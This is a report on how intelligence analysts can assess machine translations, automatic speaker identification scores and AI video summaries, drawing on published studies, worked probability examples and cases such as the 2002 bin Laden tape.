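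Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested readers who, like the analyst, had a foreign original and a translation in a language they knew well. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to read Spanish messages with English translations and choose which of two pictures each message described. In one message, a woman had stepped on letters from many languages, and the correct picture showed a decorated floor. The translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", which suggested the other picture, a wall of handwritten notes.

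Visitors with high Spanish proficiency chose equally well whatever the error, but those with some or no Spanish did worse when the translation was misleading. The type of error did not significantly affect anyone's confidence. After losing points because of errors, people were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who lacked proficiency. An analyst who knows a little of a language therefore should not count her own reading as a check on the translation.

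These results are less encouraging than the Persian ones, perhaps because the intelligence analysts had more experience and could read each comment in its thread. The visitors also had little at stake, and Xiao and colleagues constructed the translation errors. Still, they found that people often relied on bad translations, even without assuming they were correct, because they had no way to assess them. Warning such readers that machine translation makes mistakes would not give them a way to assess a translation.

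### Back-translation, scores and highlights

Back-translation is the most familiar way to check a translation one cannot read. Users have a machine translate the output back into the original language and compare the result with what they wrote. This can mislead them, because the return translation may introduce a new error or hide an old one by repairing it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) describes back-translation as a common way for users to gain confidence, but notes that its soundness is still disputed.

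*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared back-translation with automatic quality estimation. Sixty-five English-speaking physicians saw Chinese translations of hospital discharge instructions and said whether they would give each one to a patient. One group also saw a back-translation, and the other saw a quality label based on an automatic score.

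The labels improved the physicians' overall performance on a measure that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Back-translation did not, but it was better at exposing dangerous errors. For one faulty instruction about two antibiotics, 94 per cent of the back-translation group correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53 per cent of the group with labels. The scoring system had rated two of the nine most harmful translations as consistent with the original. The physicians with labels were better at accepting good translations, so back-translation may have worked partly by making physicians more suspicious of all translations.

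In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested a wider range of aids on 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants decided whether a Spanish translation of Covid-19 guidance was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer, first without help and then with one of four aids. The table shows the share of decisions that were correct with each aid, and how the wrong ones arose.

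| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

All the aids except highlighting significantly improved decisions. For the question table, a language model wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translated Spanish, so that the reader could look for answers that differed. The table worked significantly better than highlights or explanations, but not significantly better than back-translation alone. Readers rated the explanations as helpful as the question table, even though the explanations led them to abandon more correct decisions. An agency should therefore not choose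 between such aids by asking analysts which they like.

Highlighting did badly here partly because it marked Spanish words that the participants could not read. An analyst reading English would understand the highlighted words, but she would still depend on software that, in WMT25's tests of automatic evaluation, missed most of the errors that people marked.

A more serious obstacle to using the other results in intelligence work is that the physicians and the English speakers understood the original but could not read the translation, while the all-source analyst can read the translation but not the original. If she back-translates her English text, she gets a text in the caller's dialect, which she cannot read. Translating that into English again would only let her compare one machine output with another. If the first translation had wrongly put "workshop" for "orchard", "workshop" would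 probably appear in the new English text too. Ki and colleagues say that back-translation would not suit people who know only the language of the translation.

They suggest that a question table could still work for such readers if software translated the original separately and took the questions and answers from that translation. Nobody in their study tried this version. It would be an organised comparison of two translations, so it could still miss an error that appears in both. It might help with long documents, where reading two full versions side by side is tedious.

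Readers may compare two texts poorly even when they know the language of both. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people an English source beside a text presented as its translation into Chinese and back. They had prepared that text in advance, in one version that simplified the source heavily and another that kept more of its content. People rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but the ratings did not reliably differ for passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, although the faithful version kept far more of the source's wording.

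The hard passages differed from the stories in subject and style as well as difficulty, and Mao and colleagues tested the two versions in separate periods rather than assigning people to them at random. The participants also gave a single rating for overall quality, so some may have noticed the missing content and still preferred the easier text. Specific questions, such as whether both versions contain a negation, may guide analysts better than a general impression of quality.

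### Triage, reporting and the shortage of language analysts

Martindale and Carpuat recommend showing two translations side by side for triage and keeping the existing practice that analysts do not report from machine translation until someone who knows the language has verified it. This restriction is reasonable because, with one translation, the analysts got nearly three in ten sentiment judgements wrong, on a question with only a few possible answers. A report on the invented call would require more, including who is delivering what, where, and whether the sentence is negative.

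The experiment did not ask anyone to write a report, so the line is an inference from a simpler task. Newer systems would probably do better on written Persian than NLLB-200, which failed to convey the gist of almost half the comments. But the analyst would still be unable to tell which translated lines were wrong, and more fluent errors might be harder to notice.

An agency could test how safely its analysts can use machine translations they cannot check. Analysts who don't know the language would write reports from current systems' translations of the agency's own material, and language analysts would then check the reports against the originals. If serious errors were no more common than in reports based on human translation, the case for checking every report would be much weaker.

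Checking selected material takes much less work than reading everything, so an agency with too few language analysts to read all its material may still have enough to check its reports. Better triage reduces the work further. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant and that the analyst sorting them is equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant ones. At 75 per cent accuracy, she sends 300 documents to the language analysts, including 75 of the relevant ones. At 87 per cent, she sends 204, including 87 of the relevant ones. The language analysts then have about a third less to read and receive 12 more relevant documents, although triage still misses 13.

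For the final check, a language analyst need only verify the passages on which a conclusion depends. In the invented case, that means listening to a four-minute call, perhaps several times. If only one person in the agency understands the dialect, even this takes up scarce time, but far less than sorting a week's calls would.

When no such person is available, or a possible threat cannot wait, the agency can still treat the unchecked translation as a lead. The line about Thursday could justify pointing a camera at a building, because doing so would cause little harm if the translation were wrong. It would not justify stating in an assessment that the known speaker had arranged a delivery there. An urgent warning can also be worth passing on, provided that the official who receives it knows nobody has checked the translation.

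A rule that requires a check whenever an assessment relies on a translated passage does not depend on the analyst noticing an error. Agencies under pressure may instead let the person reading the translation decide whether to have it checked. *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities* (Wang, 2025) recounts a 2019 BBC report on how the US immigration service vetted refugees. The service's staff manual called pasting text into online translation tools "the most efficient approach" and let individual officers decide whether to request a human translator. Officers who cannot read the original are poorly placed to make that decision, because a fluent mistranslation gives them no reason to ask for help.

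## How speaker identification turns a voice into evidence

In the invented case, the speaker identification system has returned a man the agency already knows as a possible match for the caller. In practice, this match is not much easier to check than the translation, even though an analyst who does not know the dialect can still play two recordings and compare the voices. People compare unfamiliar voices poorly, and how far to believe a match depends as much on how many other voices the system searched as on how alike the two recordings sound.

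### Verification, search and diarisation

In everyday use, "speaker identification" covers three tasks. Verification tests whether a recording contains a particular person. Search looks for that person throughout an archive, or compares an unknown voice with the voices of everyone on a list. Diarisation marks which stretches of a recording seem to come from the same speaker, without necessarily naming anyone.

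The invented call involves all three. Diarisation has to separate the two men, or the system will compare a mixture of their voices. The search brought up the match, but the analyst needs verification before she names the man in an assessment. Even if the match is correct, a diarisation error can attribute the other man's line about the workshop to the known man. The assessment will then name the wrong person as the one who arranged the delivery.

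### From sound to score

The software first detects speech and removes silence, ringing and noise. A neural network then turns the remaining sound into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, describes systems that Johns Hopkins University and MIT built for a US government evaluation, several of which use lists of 192 numbers. Developers train such a network on recordings of thousands of people, adjusting it until recordings of one person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. No single number in the list represents a simple trait such as pitch or accent.

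To compare two recordings, the software compares their embeddings. The simplest method is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists a and b point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Many systems instead use a statistical model of how much embeddings usually vary for one person and between different people. Either way, the result is a score that means little on its own. A score of 0.7 might be unusually high for two short calls on bad lines but ordinary for two clear recordings.

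An embedding also contains more than the speaker's identity. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that recovered the spoken words, the telephone channel and the length of the recording from embeddings that worked well for speaker verification. Two different people who call over the same poor line may therefore get a higher similarity score than their voices warrant.

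Calibration converts the score into a likelihood ratio. Developers collect scores from pairs of recordings whose speakers they know, then fit a function to them, often as simple as this:

log(likelihood ratio) = a × score + b

Here a and b are numbers that the developers estimate. Villalba and colleagues added terms for whether the two recordings were in the same language and came from the same type of source. The likelihood ratio itself is:

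likelihood ratio = P(evidence | the known man is speaking) / P(evidence | someone else is speaking)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the caller is the known man than if he is someone else. Readers easily mistake this for odds of 1,000 to one that the caller is the known man.

### What a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is worth

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. In its odds form, it reads:

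odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose the match came from a search of 100,000 intercepted recordings, ten of which contain the known man. Before any comparison, the odds that a given recording contains him are about 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the odds to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent, so the caller is probably someone else even though the evidence is strong.

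A well-calibrated system gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or more to at most one in 1,000 recordings of other people. With 99,990 such recordings, that still allows about 100 false matches, while only ten recordings are of the man being sought.

In practice, nobody knows that the number is ten. If only one recording in the archive contained him, the same likelihood ratio would give a probability of about 1 per cent, and if 100 did, about 50 per cent. Other information can matter more. If the agency had good independent reason to think that one of only four men was calling, and no reason to favour any of them, the odds before the comparison would be 1 to 3. The same voice evidence would then make it 99.7 per cent probable that the caller was the known man. (Combining several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios is safe only under conditions that a later section examines.)

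Many systems report only "match" or "no match", depending on whether the score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold misses 5 per cent of the known man's recordings and falsely accepts 1 per cent of everyone else's. In this archive, the system would flag about 9.5 true matches and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. The flags would be good enough for triage, but not for naming the caller in an assessment.

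The threshold also discards information about how high a recording scored. On these figures, a "match" has a likelihood ratio of 95 (0.95 divided by 0.01), whether the recording barely passed or had the highest score in the archive. An analyst who receives the calibrated ratio for each recording can distinguish between the two.

### The argument against voiceprints

Some technical papers, laws and police laboratories call the pattern in a person's speech a voiceprint, which suggests something as fixed and individual as a fingerprint. Yang and colleagues argue that current evidence does not support the existence of any such pattern. Recordings of one person vary with emotion, tiredness, illness, age, the listener and the telephone, and the range for one person overlaps with the ranges for others. A recording of a known speaker may therefore resemble another person's speech more than some of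 the speaker's own.

They also argue that good test results cannot establish that a person's voice is unique. A low error rate shows only that the people tested could be told apart by their speech under the test conditions. Someone outside the test may have a similar voice, and the same people may be harder to tell apart ten years later on a worse line.

The idea began in intelligence work in 1943 and 1944, when researchers at Bell Laboratories investigated whether spectrograms, pictures of the energy in speech, could identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio. They proposed to keep files on known enemy speakers, check the closest visual match by listening, and record how common each feature of speech was. The surviving records do not show that anyone tested the procedure successfully. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell, promoted a simpler method of comparing spectrograms by eye and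 reported 99.65 per cent correct identifications. In a Michigan State University study of nearly 35,000 comparisons, examiners made about 6 per cent false identifications and 13 per cent false eliminations under the conditions closest to casework.

Modern systems are far better than examiners with spectrograms, and a voice need not be unique to be useful evidence. The criticism therefore applies to reporting a "voiceprint match" and leaving the reader to infer certainty, not to speaker identification in general. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* is a narrative review, and it unsurprisingly favours likelihood-ratio methods, since Zhang and Rose, who co-wrote it, have worked on them. But even if unique voiceprints existed, their proponents would still need to show that software could recover them from a four-minute call on a poor line.

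### Two hypotheses and a relevant population

Forensic specialists who use likelihood ratios start with two hypotheses, usually that the speaker is the known person and that the speaker is someone else from a relevant population. They then consider how similar the recordings are and how typical the shared features are of that population. A shared feature is weak evidence that the speaker is the known person if most of the population has it too.

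For the invented call, the relevant population might be men who speak this dialect and could have been using this line. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the known man's recordings resemble his others as closely as the call does, compared with one in 2,000 recordings of Arabic speakers in general. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.0005, or 1,000. If one in 100 recordings of men who speak the dialect resembles his that closely, the ratio for that population is only 50, because much of the similarity comes from the dialect. If the archive consists mainly of such men, an analyst who uses the ratio of 1,000 overstates the evidence twentyfold.

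Agencies cannot rely on a supplier to choose the population for them, because a general product comes with general calibration data. Forensic practice also varies. Yang and colleagues cite an INTERPOL survey, with responses from 69 countries, in which methods and ways of reporting conclusions differed widely and spectrograms were still common in several regions.

### How engineers measure the errors

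Developers most often quote the equal error rate. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches and more misses, and *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines the equal error rate as the error at the threshold where the two rates are the same. It measures how well the scores separate speakers but does not test calibration. If a fault multiplied every likelihood ratio by 1,000, the equal error rate would not change, although every figure an analyst received would be badly wrong.

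Detection cost takes account of how rare the target is and how much each kind of mistake matters. The version in the evaluation plan of NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is:

cost = P(miss) + β × P(false alarm)

where β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − P(target)) / P(target)

P(target) is the assumed share of comparisons in which the person is present. NIST sets the two costs equal and averages the results for shares of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, which make β 99 and 199. The illustrative threshold system, with 5 per cent misses and 1 per cent false alarms, has a cost of about 1.54, which is worse than the cost of 1 for a system that rejected every recording.

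The threshold system can still be useful, because how much each kind of error matters depends on the job. In triage, a false alarm may waste a few minutes, while a miss may lose the only useful call of the week. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the same system in the archive of 100,000 recordings scores about 0.15 on the same scale, where lower is better and 1 is the best anyone could do without listening to anything.

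NIST calculates the actual cost by treating each system's output as a true likelihood ratio and accepting a match only when it exceeds the threshold β. It also calculates the minimum cost, using the threshold that would have given the lowest cost. The difference between the two measures how much poor calibration raised the cost, but only near those thresholds.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, usually written Cllr, tests the whole range:

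Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and one that always gives an uninformative ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily. Before averaging, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 incurs a penalty of about 0.001 if the speakers are the same and nearly 10 if they are different. Because Cllr reflects both separation and calibration, researchers also compute the lowest value that recalibration could achieve and attribute the difference to calibration.

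*Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) reports all three measures for one system. Its equal error rate was 4.97 per cent. Its actual detection cost ranged from 0.398 to 0.432 depending on the calibration method, against a minimum of about 0.397, and its Cllr ranged from 0.203 to 0.230, against a minimum of about 0.195. An analyst who plans to argue from the likelihood ratio should ask for the system's Cllr on recordings like her own.

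### NIST's 2024 evaluation

*A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) dates NIST's first tests to 1996, when ten systems completed 4,000 comparisons. For the 2024 round, volunteers outside North America who spoke Tunisian Arabic, French and English supplied recordings by phoning friends and relatives and filming themselves talking. Systems had 10 to 60 seconds of speech in each recording of a known speaker and about 5 to 60 seconds in each test recording, and had to report a log-likelihood ratio for each comparison. Separate tracks covered audio, video images and both together.

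*The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams from 26 sites took part. Combining voice and face produced significantly better results than using either alone, and unrestricted training data also helped significantly. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of the audio results to the amount of known speech, the source, the language and the presence of several speakers. The detailed error figures below come from teams writing about their own systems. NIST's rules forbid teams to compare themselves publicly with a named rival without that rival's consent.

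The table gives Villalba and colleagues' results for their combined audio systems, which they improved after the evaluation. The "fixed" system used only the training data that NIST specified, and the "open" system used more.

| Recordings compared | Equal error rate, fixed | Equal error rate, open | Actual cost, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.85% | 3.37% | 0.331 |
| Same type of source | 4.68% | 2.98% | 0.269 |
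| Phone call against video | 6.51% | 3.77% | 0.393 |
| Same language | 5.37% | 3.16% | 0.311 |
| Different languages | 5.83% | 3.59% | 0.350 |
| Male speakers | 5.60% | 3.31% | 0.341 |
| Female speakers | 5.60% | 3.44% | 0.320 |

These are good results on hard material, but an archive search would still produce many false matches. At the threshold where the open system's two error rates are equal, it would find nearly all of the ten recordings in the illustrative archive and flag about 3,400 others. Yang and colleagues cite an equal error rate of 0.39 per cent for a recent system on VoxCeleb, a widely used benchmark. The open system's rate was almost nine times as high, so a supplier's benchmark figure may be a poor guide to performance on intercepted calls.

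A change of recording source harmed speaker identification more than a change of language did. This matters when an agency has a man's voice from a video and wants to find him in telephone calls. The small effect of language may not hold elsewhere, because Villalba and colleagues had development recordings in all three test languages. Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, describes language mismatch as a key source of errors in a competition that used 38 languages absent from its training data.

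Duration mattered less than the teams expected. When Cumani and colleagues gave their comparison model information about recording length, its equal error rate fell only from 5.09 to 4.97 per cent. Greenberg and colleagues found that some systems did better with three ten-second recordings of the known person than with three of 60 seconds. Neither result shows that very short calls are reliable, and Yang and colleagues cite another challenge in which recordings of a few seconds caused difficulty.

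Diarisation reduced the actual detection cost, a weighted measure of misses and false alarms, by at most 5 per cent in Villalba and colleagues' individual systems. Most of the videos they examined contained one or two people, with the person of interest doing most of the talking. An intercepted call in which two men interrupt each other on a single channel is likely to be harder.

The same team's results also show how easily calibration fails. It calibrated one system on the same 20 speakers it had used to adapt that system, and the actual cost in the evaluation was 1.04, worse than rejecting every recording. Calibrating on scores for held-out speakers reduced the cost to 0.395. The minimum cost was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.379 and 0.374, so the system separated the voices about equally well. An agency that calibrates a tool on its own small collection of targets could make the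 same mistake, and the equal error rate would not reveal it.

### Speakers who are harder to recognise

Averages can hide large differences between speakers. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four generations of speaker recognition software in which average performance improved but some speakers remained difficult in every generation. *Exploring individual speaker characteristics within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* (2024) examined one system and found that including vowels in the sample generally improved results, though not for everyone. Pitch and voice quality did not correlate well with poor performance, so an analyst could not pick out the difficult speakers by listening for an unusual voice. Those features might still supply evidence that the software had missed, though.

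A change in speaking style can make a speaker who is usually easy to recognise hard to recognise. In studies that Yang and colleagues review, errors rose when a system compared shouting or whispering with normal speech, or reading aloud with conversation, and scores changed as the time between recordings grew. If the agency's recordings of the known man come from speeches, they are a poor match for a quiet phone call made several years later. If the agency has enough of his calls, it can test how often the system recognises him and how often it mistakes other speakers of the dialect for him.

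### Cloned voices

Modern software can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Barrington and colleagues tested voice clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and the real person to be the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time, but recognised a recording as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

Voice cloning changes the hypotheses that the analyst has to compare. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 compares the known man with other men speaking naturally, and a good clone of his voice may produce the same ratio. If the realistic alternative is that someone cloned his voice, the evidence may hardly favour either explanation. The analyst therefore needs to know where the recording came from and to have its authenticity examined separately. Yang and colleagues note that the signs of artificial speech vary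 with the speaker and the software used, so no single test will catch every clone.

Voice cloning is a more serious possibility with some material than with other material. The maker of a recording sent to a broadcaster had time to prepare it and a reason to deceive. Cloning both voices live in an ordinary private call would take more effort, and the people doing it would have to expect the agency to be listening.

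### Can an analyst check a match by listening?

The obvious way to check a proposed match is to listen to both recordings. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a judge who did this would be more accurate than a forensic system based on automatic speaker recognition. Lay listeners heard pairs of recordings that reproduced the conditions of a real case and estimated how probable it was that both were of the same speaker. Some listeners were familiar with the language and accent, some were familiar with the language but less familiar with the accent, and others were largely unfamiliar with the language.

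The system was more accurate than the listeners, who also leaned towards judging the speakers to be different. Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with groups who discussed each pair and agreed an answer, as a jury might, and the system was again more accurate.

An analyst who does not know the man's voice therefore cannot reliably check the match by listening. Hearing a resemblance should add very little to her confidence, and hearing none is weak evidence against a well-tested system. She can still discover useful things by listening, such as that the call contains almost no speech from the supposed match, that two voices overlap throughout, or that there is speech from a television in the background.

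These experiments did not test a language analyst who has listened to the same man for years. Familiarity may make her judgement much better, and she may notice a favourite phrase or a regional pronunciation. The agency can test her accuracy with recordings whose speakers it knows, mixed with similar voices. For a new call, she should give her opinion before she sees the system's proposal, or her agreement will be weaker evidence.

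A system's written explanation of a voice match can be accurate without showing why the system made the match, which limits its use as a substitute for listening. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two voices and writes a report citing measurements such as pitch. The system had an equal error rate of 0.99 per cent on VoxCeleb, and about 82 per cent of the numbers in its reports matched the recordings. But the reports showed little tendency to pick out the features that had influenced each decision. An analyst could confirm that two voices had the same pitch, as the report stated, and learn almost nothing about why the system had matched them.

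### The bin Laden recording of November 2002

On 12 November 2002 the broadcaster Al Jazeera played an audio message said to be from Osama bin Laden. It mentioned attacks from the previous month, so if the voice was his, he had survived the war in Afghanistan. US officials said their experts believed the voice was bin Laden's but could not be completely certain. Later that month IDIAP, a Swiss research institute that had analysed the tape for French television, concluded that the speaker was probably an impostor. Newspapers reported that the institute was 95 per cent sure.

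According to press accounts, IDIAP built a model of bin Laden's voice from about an hour of genuine speech and tested it on 20 recordings known to be his. The model recognised 19 of them, which suggests a miss rate of 5 per cent. The miss rate is the probability that the model rejects a recording of bin Laden, not the probability that a rejected recording is of him.

Suppose the system would also reject 99 per cent of impostors. A rejection is then about 20 times (0.99 / 0.05) as probable if the speaker is an impostor as it is if he is bin Laden. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would end up about 95 per cent sure that the tape was false. Someone who had put the chance of an impostor at 10 per cent, perhaps because al-Qaeda had little to gain from a fake that its leader could expose, would end up about 69 per cent sure.

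One miss in 20 recordings is compatible with a true miss rate from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent, and at 25 per cent the likelihood ratio falls to about 4. The tape was also of poor quality, which could make the system miss the real bin Laden more often than it did on the test recordings. IDIAP cautioned that its study was too limited for a firm conclusion. The Swiss result gave reason to doubt any claim that the tape was certainly genuine, but it was much weaker evidence than "95 per cent sure" suggested.

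The American conclusion is harder to assess because the government did not publish its comparison. Its experts may have had better recordings and help from people who knew the voice well, and they could consider how the tape had reached Al Jazeera. An outsider would need the error rates of both methods on recordings of similar quality, including convincing imitations, to compare the two conclusions fairly.

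### The search for Ibrahim Biari

*Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), published in The New York Times on 25 April 2025, describes Israel's search for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza, during the war that followed Hamas's attack of October 2023. Unnamed Israeli and American officials told the reporters that Israeli intelligence could not find Biari and believed he was hiding in tunnels. Engineers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, added AI to an existing audio tool. Israel listened to Biari's calls, and the tool estimated where he was making them.

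On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the area and killed Biari. The monitoring group Airwars counted more than 125 civilians among the dead.

On this account, the tool's contribution was to estimate the caller's location. Recognising the voice as Biari's was a separate judgement, and the outcome suggests that it was right. People, not the tool, chose to bomb a crowded area based on an approximate location, selected the weapons and decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable. A perfect voice match would not have reduced the number of civilians nearby.

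The location estimate still mattered to the decision, because a less exact position leaves a larger area where the target might be. To judge the strike, an investigator would need to know how uncertain the estimate was, whether the officers who approved the attack knew this, and what they expected to happen to the people living there.

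## How video summaries select, describe and leave out

In the invented case, a camera records a building for twelve hours and the analyst receives six minutes of clips. Summarisation software can also list the objects and activities it has detected, with the time of each, or describe the day in prose. The conclusions the analyst can draw about the day depend on which of these she has.

The clips are genuine footage, so the analyst can believe what she sees in them, but they leave out more than 99 per cent of the recording. A list can cover all twelve hours, although it includes only the kinds of object and activity that developers have trained the software to recognise. A written description is the quickest to read, but she can't tell from it which parts came from the footage and which the model added.

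### From footage to detections

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces about 1.3 million frames in twelve hours. Software often analyses only a sample of them, taken at fixed intervals or whenever the picture changes. An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in a frame and adds a label and a confidence score, such as "van, 0.92". A tracker then links boxes in successive frames that seem to contain the same object, so that several hundred boxes are recorded as one van arriving, stopping and leaving. If a man walks behind the van, the tracker may lose him and count him as a second man when he reappears.

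An activity recogniser analyses how tracked people and objects move across a series of frames and assigns labels such as "person unloads vehicle". Each step uses the output of the previous one, much as a translation model works from a transcript. If the detector misses a man in a shadow, the tracker cannot follow him, and the activity recogniser cannot label him as taking a package.

### What sampling misses

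Suppose that one man hands another a small package beside the building, and that this takes three seconds. If the software samples one frame every ten seconds, it captures the hand-over only when a sampling moment falls within those three seconds. For an event of d seconds and an interval of s seconds, the chance is:

P(at least one sampled frame) = d / s, or 1 if d is greater than s

The chance that a sampled frame catches the hand-over is 30 per cent, assuming the hand-over is equally likely to begin at any point between two samples. In the other 70 per cent of cases, no sampled frame shows it, so no later step can recover it, however good the detector is.

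Even when the software captures the hand-over, it has only one frame of two men with a package between them, which does not show who gave it to whom. The software would have to sample every three seconds, and analyse 14,400 frames instead of 4,320, to be sure of capturing the hand-over at all. Sampling every 1.5 seconds would guarantee two frames, which might show the direction, but the software would then have to analyse 28,800.

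Fixed sampling works much better for longer events. A van parked for 20 minutes appears in 120 of the sampled frames. Sampling more densely when the picture changes can help with brief events, but two men at the edge of a wide view may change less of the picture than a tree moving in the wind.

### How software chooses six minutes

Choosing the clips is an optimisation problem. The software divides the recording into segments and looks for the set that does best on a formula such as this:

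score = total relevance + λ × coverage − μ × repetition

The chosen segments can last no more than 360 seconds in total. Each segment has a relevance score, coverage measures how well the chosen set represents the whole recording, and repetition is the sum of the similarities between every pair of chosen segments. The developers set the weights λ and μ.

Suppose a summary can include only two of three segments, and coverage is equal whichever two the software picks. The van's arrival has a relevance score of 9, a second clip of people carrying boxes has 8, and the hand-over has 2, because scores are higher for large moving objects. If the arrival and the second box clip together lose 5 points for repetition, that pair scores 12, while the arrival and the hand-over score 11, so the analyst never sees the hand-over. If the penalty is 7, the first pair scores 10 and the hand-over is included.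 A measure based on contact between people would have ranked the hand-over first under either penalty.

Whoever sets the relevance measure and the weights therefore decides much of what the analyst sees, usually before anyone knows what question she will ask. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), whose work Babuta and colleagues gave as a military example, built a system that treats unfamiliar movement as important. *Applying Video Summarization to Aerial Surveillance* (Pitstick, Hansen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system detects and tracks objects, discards those that stay still and cuts the remaining tracks into short clips of motion. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each clip and then tries to rebuild it. It makes larger errors when the movement is unfamiliar, so the system puts the clips with the largest errors into the summary. The network continues to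 learn as the video runs.

To make a summary of a fixed length, the system scores longer segments in the same way. It then uses a knapsack algorithm to choose the segments with the highest total rebuilding error that fit within that length.

This measure is reasonable for an analyst who wants to know whether anything unusual happened. It is less suitable for one who wants to know whether a man visits every day, because a routine visit becomes easier to rebuild each time. The step that discards still objects would also remove a car parked outside the building all day, perhaps with someone watching from inside it.

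Tests of such a system also depend on what someone considers important. For one of SEI's collections, people marked clips of fast cars, turning cars and pedestrians crossing the road as key. Software could find all of these and still leave out a hand-over. On two public collections, SumMe and TVSum, the system's choices had F-measures of 0.377 and 0.515 against reference selections, where 1 is full agreement. Those were the highest scores among the methods Pitstick and colleagues compared, though the lead on TVSum was only 0.005.

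### How a model describes a video

A video-language model writes one token at a time, as a translation model does, but it works from frames instead of a foreign sentence. It converts each frame into tokens and can accept only a limited number of tokens at once. If a frame takes up 250 tokens and the limit is 200,000, for example, the model can accept 800 frames, or one every 54 seconds of the twelve hours. The chance that any of these frames shows the three-second hand-over is then below 6 per cent.

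Developers can get round the limit by having the model describe ten minutes at a time and then summarise its own descriptions. This lets it use many more frames, but if the description of the relevant ten minutes omits the hand-over, the summary of the day cannot include it.

A model can also describe something that did not happen, just as speech transcripts can contain invented text. If the sampled frames show a van, an open door and a man holding a box between them, the model may write that he carried the box into the building, because deliveries usually go that way. If he was carrying it out, the assessment in the invented case would get the direction wrong, even though the summary would read as naturally as a correct one.

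Many tests of written descriptions use clips of a few seconds, or multiple-choice questions that a model can sometimes answer from general knowledge without the video. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how well the model will describe a twelve-hour recording. An agency could learn more by hiding one brief event late in a long recording and asking the model what happened. It could also ask about a visitor who never came, or play footage of a delivery backwards. A model that still describes boxes being carried in when the footage runs backwards is not using the order of the frames.

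### Missing events and false ones

An analyst can check a false detection. If a video summary lists "person transfers object, 14:10", she can open the recording at 14:10 and see a man adjusting his coat. The footage may be too blurred to settle the matter, but she knows which few seconds to examine.

She has no such starting point for an event that the software left out. The summary shows the same van and boxes whether the hand-over never happened or the software missed it, so she cannot tell which by rewatching the six minutes, however carefully. In one of SEI's studies, 15 people watched the original at three times normal speed before rating summaries, so they could notice what was missing, but an analyst with time to do that would hardly need the summary.

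The absence of an event from a video summary can be very weak evidence that it did not happen. Suppose the software has a 30 per cent chance of sampling a hand-over, recognises half of those it samples and includes 80 per cent of those it recognises in the clips. The analyst then sees only 12 per cent of real hand-overs. A summary without a hand-over is therefore 88 per cent as likely when one happened as when none did (a likelihood ratio of 0.88). An analyst who had thought a hand-over as likely as not should lower her estimate only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

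An event's absence from the product can be much better evidence that it didn't happen when the event is long and the product is a list. The analyst wants to write that only one vehicle came to the building. A second van that stopped for five minutes would appear in 30 sampled frames. Suppose the chance of a second van was 50 per cent before she checked the list, and the list would include 95 per cent of such visits and no false ones. Finding no second van on it should then reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. The six-minute summary supports her statement far less, because it penalises repetition and so may leave out a second van that looks like the first. She should base the claim on the list, or have someone search the recording for vehicles.

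An agency can estimate how often its software misses things by having people watch a random sample of the discarded footage. Public tests give a rougher estimate.

### NIST's activity detection tests

NIST, which also runs the speaker recognition evaluations, has tested software that finds activities in long recordings. *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten teams whose software searched 140 hours of video for 37 activities. NIST ran the software on its own computers so the teams could not see the test videos.

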